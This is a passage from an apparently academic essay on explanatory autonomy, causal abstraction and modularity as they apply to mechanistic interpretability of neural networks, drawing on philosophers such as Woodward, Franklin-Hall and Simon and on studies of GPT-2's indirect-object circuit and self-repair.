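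He also considers whether semi-detachment only seems common because scientists choose problems where they can find it. Even the Game of Life has some patterns, such as gliders, that can be described without tracking individual cells. He answers that modellers apply the same methods to almost any population or gas and usually succeed, though they sometimes have to add more higher-level variables. Interpretability researchers cannot yet give this answer as confidently, because many of their best-known circuits come from narrow tasks that they selected. A head that copies names in sentences about Mary and John may be a special case, like a glider in an otherwise empty grid.

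### Objections from both sides

Some philosophers think Strevens's term "autonomy" is too generous. Mechanists hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts, activities and organization that produce it. In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver applied this view to functional analysis, in which psychologists divide a capacity such as memory into simpler capacities. They called such analyses mechanism sketches, incomplete descriptions of a mechanism in which a black box marks a gap for neuroscientists to fill. De Vivo's *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation* reports their conclusion that functional analyses lack explanatory autonomy from neuroscience, and opposes it with a pragmatic conception of autonomy.

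Strevens and the mechanists disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Both think that filling in a black box improves an explanation, so neither accepts intellectual autonomy. Strevens adds that the person who drew the sketch need not be the one to fill it in, which a mechanist can accept. *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations* (2007) combines the two positions in its title. In interpretability, the mechanists' view is a useful warning about labels. If "copies names" marks a gap in an explanation, a researcher who gives a head that label has stated what an account of its weights must explain, but has not yet explained it.

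But it is not clear when a mechanist's explanation would be complete. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that mechanists reject models that state only what a whole system does with its inputs, since these treat the system as a black box. For GPT-2 small, such a model might be the rule that the network completes a sentence with whichever name occurred only once. Wang and colleagues looked inside the network and found 26 heads, but each head can also be treated as a black box and explained by its parts, and so on down to the transistors. Franklin-Hall objects that the mechanists' core conditions allow an enormous range of models for any phenomenon. A researcher therefore cannot choose among these models just by following the instruction to look inside.

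Her own proposal, the causal economy account, counts detail against an explanation. A complete explanation cites the causes that best combine abstraction, which lets them be stated briefly, with robustness, which means that the outcome would still have occurred if other circumstances had been somewhat different. If the cause described by "this head copies names" makes the outcome almost as robust as the causes described by a page of inequalities, the short description might be the whole explanation and not a sketch of one. The head's explanation would then have more than practical autonomy. Showing this would require a way to weigh the detail in a description against the robustness it captures, which is much like the difficulty that reviewers found in Strevens's three standards.

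Weiskopf defends a stronger autonomy in *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* (2020). Cognitive models describe the mind in terms of things like memory stores and the operations on them. He thinks these models can explain in their own right, and that a model can lack neural detail without being deficient. He calls the amount of detail in a model a fundamentally pragmatic choice. Strevens could say the same about black boxes, but he would add that some choices leave out part of the explanation.

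Weiskopf also notes that scientists with several models of one system, as in climate science and the study of insect colonies, face the problem of integrating them into a coherent picture. This is also a problem for Strevens, because if the models do not have to share parts, as Weiskopf's view allows, a psychologist's memory store may have no counterpart for a neuroscientist to describe. The psychologist's explanation might still be good, but one could not defend its omissions by saying that someone else will explain how the memory store works inside.

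Another position is that lower-level science can explain autonomy itself. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, argues that nerve signals really are autonomous from the motions of individual ions across the cell membrane, and that this is compatible with reductive explanation. His argument is close to Strevens's project of explaining semi-detachment, and it suggests that researchers sometimes have to examine the contents of a black box to learn why a higher-level explanation works without them.

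### The argument for networks

The argument below is a reconstruction that combines Strevens's account of the sciences with the practice of interpretability research. Neither he nor the interpretability researchers discussed here have put it forward in this form.

1. Dividing explanatory work is efficient.
2. Researchers may treat a part as a black box if its interface is stable and if others can open the box and fit their results back into the explanation.
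3. Components of neural networks meet this condition.
4. Researchers may therefore explain those components as autonomous units.

The first premise is plausible for any network too large for one group to analyze completely. It gives researchers a reason to use black boxes, while the second premise covers when they may do so, by setting out what a division of labour needs in order to work. The interface consists of the inputs that a part receives and the outputs that it passes on, as the higher-level explanation describes them. If the interface shifts whenever something else in the network changes, the group studying the circuit cannot rely on it, and the group studying the part does not know which behaviour to explain. If nobody can open the box, or if the findings cannot be matched to the part as the circuit group described it, there is no division of labour, and the explanation just lacks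 the omitted detail.

The toy head illustrates a successful match. One group reports that the head raises the score of the name it attends to. Another group studies the matrix and derives the two inequalities, which entail the first group's report. Together, their findings explain how the weights lead to the choice of name, and neither group had to do the other's work. If the second group had found that w₁₂ was greater than w₂₂, the first group's label would have been wrong for "John", and the circuit would have needed a new explanation.

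Something like this has happened with the Name Mover Heads, which other researchers later classified as name copiers from the weights alone. The Backup Name Mover Heads are less encouraging, because what they pass on depends on whether the main heads are working. The interface could include this dependence by describing such a head as copying names only if the main heads fail. That interface might be stable, but researchers would have to study the main heads as well to describe it, and each such dependence makes the division of labour less useful.

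The third premise is an empirical claim, and nothing in Strevens's argument supports it. It may be true of some components and false of others in the same network. Distributed representation is a problem for this premise. In the four-neuron layer described earlier, the effect of disabling neuron 3 depended on whether neuron 1 was working, so no one could have described neuron 3's contribution on its own.

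Even if all three premises are true, they support only practical autonomy. They concern how much work research takes and the conditions under which people can share it, and on the kairetic account the difference-making facts about a head's weights would still improve the explanation. The permission to black-box can also lapse. If software could analyze every head in a circuit within minutes and present the results intelligibly, there would be much less reason to treat the heads as black boxes, even though the network would be the same. An argument for intellectual autonomy would still hold after such a change, but it would need a premise about the network itself, for example that the weights make no further difference to the outcome once the interface is fixed.

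## When omitted detail makes no difference

To defend the explanatory autonomy of a higher-level account of a network component, researchers would have to show that lower-level details make no further difference to the outcome once the higher-level description is fixed. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls this conditional irrelevance. Neural networks are unusually well suited to testing for it because experimenters can set any activation to any value.

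### Proportionality, stability and conditional irrelevance

On Woodward's interventionist view of causation, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changes X would change Y. An intervention is an idealized experimental manipulation that can affect Y only through X. A causal claim can meet this undemanding condition and still be a poor explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour caused the pecking, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. But saying that the red colour caused it is more informative, because this also conveys that the pigeon would have pecked at a maroon target.

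Woodward calls this virtue proportionality. Other things being equal, we should prefer the causal claims that more fully represent how the outcome depends on its causes. A separate virtue is stability, the extent to which a causal relationship holds when background conditions change.

Proportionality sometimes permits a coarser description without requiring it. Someone could list every shade of every colour and state which ones make the pigeon peck. The list would convey the same dependence as the word "red", along with many distinctions that nobody needs. The coarser description is good enough because, given that the target is red, its exact shade makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks.

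The general condition involves a higher-level variable S, the lower-level state *m* that gives S its value, and an outcome Y. The lower-level state is irrelevant to Y, conditional on S, if

Y(do(S = s, m = m₁)) = Y(do(S = s, m = m₂))

for every value *s* and every two lower-level states m₁ and m₂ that give S that value. The word "do" means that an experimenter sets the values by intervention. Woodward also requires that S and *m* each make a difference to Y when nothing is held fixed. This excludes cases in which the lower-level state never mattered at all.

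Conditional irrelevance is stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that some different lower-level states give S the same value. Conditional irrelevance also requires that all states giving S the same value have the same effect on Y. Two heads with different weights might both count as name copiers and still affect the output differently, which would be multiple realization without conditional irrelevance. Conditional irrelevance also depends on the outcome, since a detail that is irrelevant to one outcome may matter to another.

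Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, restates the idea in terms of probabilities, so that it covers laws and other regularities as well as causes. Let A be the fact that the water in a kettle boils, B the fact that its temperature is 100°C, and *b* the exact motion of its molecules. The motion is relevant when considered alone, since P(A | b) > P(A). But it adds little or nothing once we know the temperature:

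P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B)

The relation is only approximate because some lower-level states, which she calls deviant microstates, fit B but do not lead to A. An example is a Game of Life grid on which a piece of debris will hit a glider and destroy it. Scientists can often exclude such cases by stating background conditions, just as we assume that the kettle is not on top of Everest. Woodward also allows for exceptions, such as very rare arrangements of a gas's molecules.

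Robertson argues that autonomy applies to particular facts, not whole theories. Evolutionary biologists can explain why European robins migrate without considering quantum mechanics, but explaining how the birds navigate requires quantum mechanics. Similarly, the details of an attention head's weights might matter for one of the network's behaviours but not another.

Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one when conditional irrelevance holds, and intellectual autonomy requires no more than that. His claim doesn't settle Kitcher's dispute with the reductionists, which here is about whether explaining why S has its value would also improve the explanation of Y.

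Woodward also compares only explanations that someone can set out. Nobody can derive stock prices from particle physics, so he does not treat the supposed physical explanation of the stock market as a competitor to the economic one. Networks are different, because software can carry out and record every multiplication that leads from a sentence to the word "Mary". People could not follow such a record, but Woodward allows that a derivation can count as set out even so. The lower-level explanation of GPT-2 small's answer therefore competes with the higher-level one, whose defence has to rest on conditional irrelevance. Woodward does not expect conditional irrelevance to hold everywhere. He thinks facts about the brain probably matter to many psychological phenomena even given the psychological facts, and that an explanation combining both would then be better.

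### Two readers of one state

Suppose two neurons have activations x₁ and x₂, and a later unit Y fires when their sum, S = x₁ + x₂, exceeds 3. If S is 4, Y fires whether the activations are 1 and 3 or 2 and 2. Someone explaining why Y fired can therefore cite the sum and leave out the two activations.

Suppose a second unit, Z, takes the same two activations but weights them differently. It computes T = 1.5x₁ + x₂ and fires when T exceeds 4.75.

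| Activations | S = x₁ + x₂ | Does Y fire? | T = 1.5x₁ + x₂ | Does Z fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 4 | Yes | 4.5 | No |
| (2, 2) | 4 | Yes | 5 | Yes |

The two states still have the same effect on Y, but they affect Z differently. If the network's answer depends on both Y and Z, a description that gives only the sum of the two neurons' activations leaves out something that matters, even though the neurons themselves have not changed. Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on every later part that takes in the activations (every "reader") as well as on the part being described.

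Repairing the description by including T as well as S would leave no lower-level detail to omit, because the two sums together determine both activations (x₁ = 2(T − S) and x₂ = 3S − 2T). A researcher could still leave out how far each sum is from its threshold, but only if no other reader uses that information. Higher-level descriptions of a layer can omit the most detail when its readers use only a few combinations of its activations.

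The same considerations apply to an attention head. Later layers receive only the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, so once that vector is fixed, the head's weights can make no further difference to the network's answer. But this is true of every head, whatever it does, and the label "copies names" is much less specific than a vector. The label is enough only if all the vectors that would count as copying "Mary" have the same effect on the outcome through every later head, every later layer of neurons, and the final matrix that produces the scores. Wang and colleagues tested the copying on its own by looking at which tokens would score highest, which is good evidence about the final matrix but not about the later heads and layers of neurons.

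### The choice of variables

Conditional irrelevance is easy to achieve if one can define the higher-level variable however one likes. For example, V could be 1 for every state of the two neurons that makes Y fire and 0 for every other state. Once V is fixed, nothing else about the neurons makes a difference to Y, even if the states that make Y fire have nothing else in common. But saying that Y fired because the neurons were in one of the states that make it fire explains very little.

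Franklin-Hall makes a related objection to interventionism. The theory counts anything that can take at least two values as a variable, and she argues that this freedom undermines its attempts to show that some higher-level explanations are superior. One of her counterexamples, as Woodward describes it, is a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the variable satisfied Woodward's earlier definition of proportionality, even though it leaves out every other colour.

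Franklin-Hall argues that requiring a variable to cover all the possibilities would not solve the problem, because the best variable would then lump together every way of making the pigeon peck. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. The explanation would then be that the target was red or one of these other things happened, and we would learn far too little about why the pigeon pecked.

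Woodward answers the scarlet-and-cyan example by making proportionality comparative. The variable "red or not red" is better because it captures more of what the pecking depends on. He responds to the lumped variable by pointing out that experimenters can tickle the pigeon without changing the target, and can blindfold it without preventing the tickling from working. Separate variables represent these facts, which the lumped variable hides.

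This is convincing for the pigeon, because we already know that tickling and colour are different. It is less helpful for a network, where the sum S also lumps together two activations that an experimenter could change separately. Woodward does not offer a general rule for when lumping is acceptable. Franklin-Hall thinks every causal theory of explanation faces some version of this problem. Interpretability researchers face it too, because they have to discover which combinations of activations to treat as a single variable.

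### Swapping variables between runs

Researchers can test such a choice using causal abstraction, a formal relation under which interventions on a higher-level model match interventions on the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) take the general definition from Beckers and Halpern (2019) and credit Atticus Geiger and colleagues with extending it to neural networks. The higher-level model is an algorithm with one or more intermediate variables. An invertible alignment map converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, and researchers assign some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm.

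Sutter and colleagues use one task from Geiger's group that involves taking four items and deciding whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. An algorithm for this could first compute L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair matches), then answer "true" if L and R are the same. The question is whether a network trained on the task uses this algorithm.

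Suppose, for illustration, that a layer of two neurons encodes L and R, each of which is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, in the activations

h₁ = L + R and h₂ = L − R

and that the rest of the network answers "true" when h₁ is larger than h₂ in absolute value. Neither neuron encodes L by itself, but an alignment map can recover both variables, since L = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and R = (h₁ − h₂)/2.

An experimenter then runs the network on a base input, (a, a, b, c), and a source input, (d, e, f, f), where different letters stand for different items. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces the value of L in the base run with its value from the source run.

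| Run | L | R | h₁ | h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (a, a, b, c) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | False |
| Source: (d, e, f, f) | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | False |
| Base with L from the source | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | True |

To produce the last row, the experimenter converts the base run's activations into the coordinates (+1, −1), replaces the first coordinate with −1, and converts the result back into the activations (−2, 0). The network then outputs "true", matching the algorithm's output when L and R are both −1. Neither the base input nor the source input gives "true" by itself, so the swap did not just copy the source run's output. Replacing one neuron's activation at a time would have left the output at "false", because h₁ is 0 in both runs and changing h₂ from 2 to −2 does not change its absolute value.

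Researchers repeat this swap for thousands of pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With two possible answers, guessing would yield about 50 percent.

The test is closely related to conditional irrelevance. The source input could have been any input whose first pair did not match. If L is all that matters about the first pair, every such source must produce the same answer. High accuracy across many sources is therefore evidence that, once L is fixed, the other differences between the sources are irrelevant to the answer.

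### Why an unrestricted map makes the test too easy

In practice, nobody knows the right alignment map in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, trains a map so that swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts, while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. Their maps are linear, which means that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, as in the example above. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

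1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
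5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Their result concerns swaps of values that some input can produce, which are the swaps that researchers usually make.

The proof constructs a very complicated map from activations to coordinates. Because different inputs produce different activations, the map can make each coordinate identify the whole input by itself. The coordinate set aside for L, for example, then encodes all four items. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no input would have produced, and this combination contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. The map has to convert the combination back into activations, but nothing determines which ones, so it can be defined to produce activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. In effect, the map is a huge lookup table that carries out the algorithm, and the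 network does little more than output the result.

The problem with V also arises here. Someone who can define the variables without restriction can make an algorithm pass the test whatever the network is doing, so two algorithms that solve the task in quite different ways would both pass.

A proof that such a map exists does not show that training can find one, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. Their non-linear maps were neural networks whose computations can be run backwards. They tested maps on a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained to more than 99 percent accuracy on the matching task. With linear maps, L and R were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore have concluded that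 the network represents L and R mainly in its early layers.

They then tried the maps on untrained networks with random weights. On the matching task, the most complex map was still more than 80 percent accurate. They also tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second. With non-linear maps, accuracy reached 100 percent in randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so they do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. Their activations contained information about the sentence, and the trained map evidently used it to work out which name was repeated.

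Some maps that the theorem guarantees were hard to find. For the matching task, the researchers also tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is an exact copy of the first item, and all their maps stayed near 50 percent accuracy. When they trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps instead of 1.28 million, it was more than 99 percent accurate on those swaps. They conclude that their maps were probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof, though a map could memorize a short list of cases.

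### Restricted maps and new names

One response is to allow only linear maps. Some evidence for this comes from the 410-million-parameter model, which began to do the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. The most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began, so its accuracy could not show whether the model had learned the task.

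But restricting the map in this way assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, so a linear map might miss a variable that the network uses. Linear maps also sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the model itself did on the task, so even they may have learned part of the task themselves. More complex maps may find variables that the network doesn't use, and there is no agreed way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They note that an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, raised the same problem and never resolved it.

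Another response is to test the map on cases unlike its training cases. The 100 percent result was for new sentences, but the names in them had appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing in the 410-million-parameter model, they could no longer find a successful map for the randomly initialised version, even with their complex maps. For the fully trained version, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

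This seems a better test than banning complex maps, because a lookup table has no entries for new names, while a network that tracks which name is repeated should do so for any name. It also partly answers Franklin-Hall's objection, since researchers would have a reason to prefer some variables to others besides their success on the original cases. But how much it rules out depends on how different the new cases are, as the contrast between new sentences and new names shows. The evidence so far comes from one simple algorithm and one size of model. A sensible further precaution would be to run every test on a randomly initialised copy of the network and give little weight to any map that also succeeds there.

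If a map passes these tests, researchers have some reason to leave out the exact activations when they explain how the network chose a name. The activations may still matter to other things the network does. On other texts, a part like Z might use the same activations differently, and swaps that only involve sentences about who gave something to whom would not reveal this.

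## What makes a part of a network a module

Black-boxing a component is safest when the component is a module, with a stable interface and much stronger interactions within it than with the rest of the network. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates why with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, because they couldn't tell that one dial was right until all the others were right too. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they would need only about 50 attempts per dial on average, or 500 in all. Ten people could also work on one dial each.

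### Near-decomposability

Few real systems have parts as independent as the clicking dials. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, while the partitions between cubicles in each room insulate badly. The table below, part of a larger one in his paper, shows how fast heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. A1, A2 and A3 are in one room, B1 and B2 are in another, and a zero means that two cubicles share no wall.

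| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

The large numbers all fall in two blocks, one for each room. Temperatures within a room even out in hours, while differences between rooms last for days. In general, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. Once each room has a uniform temperature, the heat flow between these two rooms is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 times the difference between their temperatures. One thermometer per room is then enough to calculate the flow, because the earlier differences between cubicles have become conditionally irrelevant.

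Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable but that many natural ones are. He also allowed for exceptions within a system, such as consumption in an economy. Most industries depend strongly on only a few others, but consumers are strongly linked to nearly every industry, so economists have to treat consumption separately.

Researchers could make a similar table for a neural network by recording how much an intervention on one component changes each of the others. They would learn little from a transformer's wiring alone, since its components all share the residual stream. The idea of drawing boundaries where interactions are weak carries over to transformers, but Simon's results about the short and long run don't carry over directly. Those results describe systems that settle over time, whereas a transformer runs each layer once per token, so a head has no period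 in which to settle before other heads affect it.

### Three kinds of module

A structural module is a group of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to everything else, while a functional module is a part with one stable role. Neither implies the other, because a tightly connected group may do several jobs, and neurons scattered across a network may do one job together. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), similarly distinguishes dividing a system by the physical properties of its parts from dividing it by what the parts contribute. Localization is the further step of showing which part performs which operation. In a neural network, the structure is usually a pattern of weights rather than a piece of hardware. Rabiza assumes that neurons count as parts because they are mathematical abstractions of the hardware that runs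 them.

Psychologists often use a third notion of a module, from Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's modules are systems such as those for vision and for understanding speech. Their most important property is encapsulation: they can use only a limited part of what the person knows. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. A part of a network can have a stable role without being encapsulated. A Name Mover Head, for example, copies names, but which name it copies depends on information from many earlier heads.

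### The carving objection

A nerve cell releases neurotransmitters when it is exposed to them. The textbook explanation cites membranes, ion channels and the movement of ions. Franklin-Hall compares this with an explanation that divides the cell into four chunks of about equal length. The neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. This second explanation is true and describes real causes, but it is a bad one. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error and argues that mechanists have no principle that rules it out.

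She tests several criteria, mostly from the philosopher Carl Craver. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with different instruments, manipulate it to change other things, and find it in healthy cells. Its relevant properties are also stable wherever the behaviour of the whole neuron is stable. If mechanists required the most stable parts possible, only the basic constituents of physics would qualify. Craver also proposed that changing a genuine component can change what the whole does, and that activating the whole can change what the component does. Quarter-neurons pass this test too. Mechanists could accept whichever parts competent scientists use, but this would not explain why they are right to use them.

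Someone could do the same with GPT-2 small by dividing its twelve layers into four blocks of three and saying that each block alters the residual stream until the last one makes "Mary" the most likely word. Patching a block's output can change the answer, and changing the sentence changes what each block does. Near-decomposability does not solve the problem by itself, because molecules interact mainly with their neighbours. Cutting a neuron into quarters therefore cuts across relatively few interactions, and the quarters might count as nearly decomposable subsystems.

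Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to something should check whether the network can still do the computation without it, and those who find a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of those neurons would be enough. One way of dividing the network into parts can then do better than another if it leads to correct predictions that the other does not make, though this does not tell us in general what makes a part genuine.

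### Atomism and context

Many philosophers think that some systems cannot be decomposed, because what each part does depends on the others. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston argues that they are attacking an unnecessarily strong view of decomposition, which he calls atomism. It holds that we can specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and that we should explain the system by starting from these functions. An atomist can accept that a part needs the right background conditions to work, but not that changing those conditions changes its function.

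Burnston agrees that complex systems refute atomism, but he thinks we can still decompose them if we can say what each part does in a given context, and if the parts differ in how their functions change between contexts. He calls this view contextualism. His example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists traditionally describe as representing motion. About 94 percent of its cells also respond to depth, and they can represent depth when nothing is moving. Dividing MT into a motion part and a depth part would not save atomism, because the same cells respond to both. Even so, neuroscientists can predict that MT will represent depth whether or not an object moves, and can distinguish MT from areas that represent other features.

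A serious worry is that contextualism may lead to a regress. If a part's function depends on its context, and that context depends on other parts, an explanation may have to include more and more of the system. Burnston treats whether this happens as an empirical question and accepts that some systems may be too integrated to decompose.

Contextualism also makes it harder to divide the research among groups. If atomism were true, one group could find out what a part does and give the result to the others. On the contextualist view, the group also needs to know which contexts change the part's function, and may have to study the rest of the system to find out.

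### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is a good test case for these ideas. In 2022, their account of it was, as far as they knew, the most detailed attempt to explain a language model's natural behaviour from input to output. The model is tiny by current standards, but few circuits have received as much scrutiny.

They worked backwards from the output by path patching, which replaces what a component sends along chosen routes with what it would have sent for a sentence with other names, and leaves its other routes unchanged. They first looked for the heads that most directly affected the scores of the two names, then for the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

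| Class | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Carry information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction Heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal where the first "John" was |
| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal its position |
| S-Inhibition Heads (four) | At the end of the sentence, pass on these signals and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
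| Name Mover Heads (three) | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover Heads (two) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (eight) | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are disabled |

Some of the interfaces between these classes were simple. The Induction and Duplicate Token Heads could have signalled either which name was repeated or where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing changes to these heads' outputs with patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves, which lowered the logit difference. Altering the position produced at least 88 percent of that drop, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8 percent. These heads mainly pass on a position, so someone studying the later heads could ignore much about the earlier ones.

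The roles also suggest a way to make the model fail. If it finds the right name by ruling out repeated ones, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tried passages that introduce both names and then add a sentence about Mary alone, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so in 0.4 percent. Nobody would have expected this difference from dividing the network into four blocks of layers, which is a reason to prefer dividing it into heads. The result supports the circuit only modestly because, as Wang and colleagues admit, people could have thought of these examples without it.

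The Induction Heads support contextualism. Researchers first described induction heads as continuing repeated patterns, so that after "A B … A" they make "B" more likely. Two of the heads in this circuit did that when Wang and colleagues gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens. In the Mary-and-John sentences, however, later heads use the Induction Heads' output as a pointer to a position. An atomist might look for a single description that covers both uses, such as "finds what followed the last occurrence of this token and passes on information about it". That description may be right, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the pointer works.

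The boundary of the circuit is less clear than the roles of the heads inside it. With everything outside it disabled, the circuit produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so matching the model's performance does not show that a circuit includes every head that matters. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes made little difference to how well the two agreed. But when they searched for the sets that made the two disagree most, they found a gap as large as 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes. Heads outside the circuit evidently matter a great deal after some removals, so the circuit is not clearly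 a module.

A table of pairwise interactions like Simon's could miss dependencies that appear only when several components are disabled together. Wang and colleagues found that only the first MLP layer was essential to the task when they disabled the layers one at a time, but the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the other MLP layers at once.

### Self-repair

When researchers disable one part of a network, later parts often compensate, which is known as self-repair. The backup heads were an early example. Before the ablation, four of them already behaved much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured "John" in different ways. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do after damage better than what they normally do.

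Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated entire attention layers in language models trained without dropout and found that another layer would compensate, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

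Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect (DE), the amount that its output adds to the score of the correct next token without the help of later components. If no later component responded to the loss of the head, the score would change by exactly as much as the direct effect did. Any discrepancy is self-repair:

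self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

For example, suppose ablating a head removes its entire direct effect of 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for more than half of the loss.

They ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score of the correct token even rose when they removed a head that had been supporting it. In a smaller Pythia model, they found a head whose substantial direct effect had no clear correlation with the effect of ablating it. An ablation study could easily have missed that head's contribution.

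Some of the repair does not involve another component taking over. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the vector, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds to the ablation, the score changes by

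Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, although no other head has started copying anything. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30 percent of self-repair. Rescaling resembles consumption in Simon's economy because it links every component to all the others, however well separated they are otherwise.

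They also found neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components have written and erase less of it after an ablation. Only a few neurons do this for any one text, and which ones do it varies from text to text, so a researcher could not simply add a fixed list of them to the description of a head.

A network can repair itself and still have modules. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain region that mice use to plan movements, with one half in each hemisphere. After researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The two halves therefore seem to be partly redundant modules, either of which can restore the other. Silencing only one half would not have revealed this, and researchers who study networks likewise need to disable components in combination.

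### Modularity in trained networks

Direct evidence that ordinary networks are modular is mixed. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick looked for what they call structural compositionality, where a network splits a task into subroutines and carries them out in separate subnetworks. They trained vision and language models on tasks that combine two subroutines, then searched for a subset of the weights sufficient for one of them. If removing that subset left the other subroutine working, the two were at least partly separate. They often found this, which is good evidence for functional modules. But they had designed the tasks to have two parts, and it is harder to know what subroutines to look for in a model trained on ordinary text.

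McGrath and colleagues also found some evidence that layers interact weakly. In their experiments, ablating one layer typically affected only a few later layers, and they describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled. This suggests that most entries in a table of interactions between layers would be small.

More recent work suggests that the large entries may not form separate blocks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. For example, if one layer adds (1, 0), the next might add (−0.2, 0.98), which cancels a fifth of the first layer's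 contribution and adds a component in a new direction. Layers further apart mostly had similarities of zero or above.

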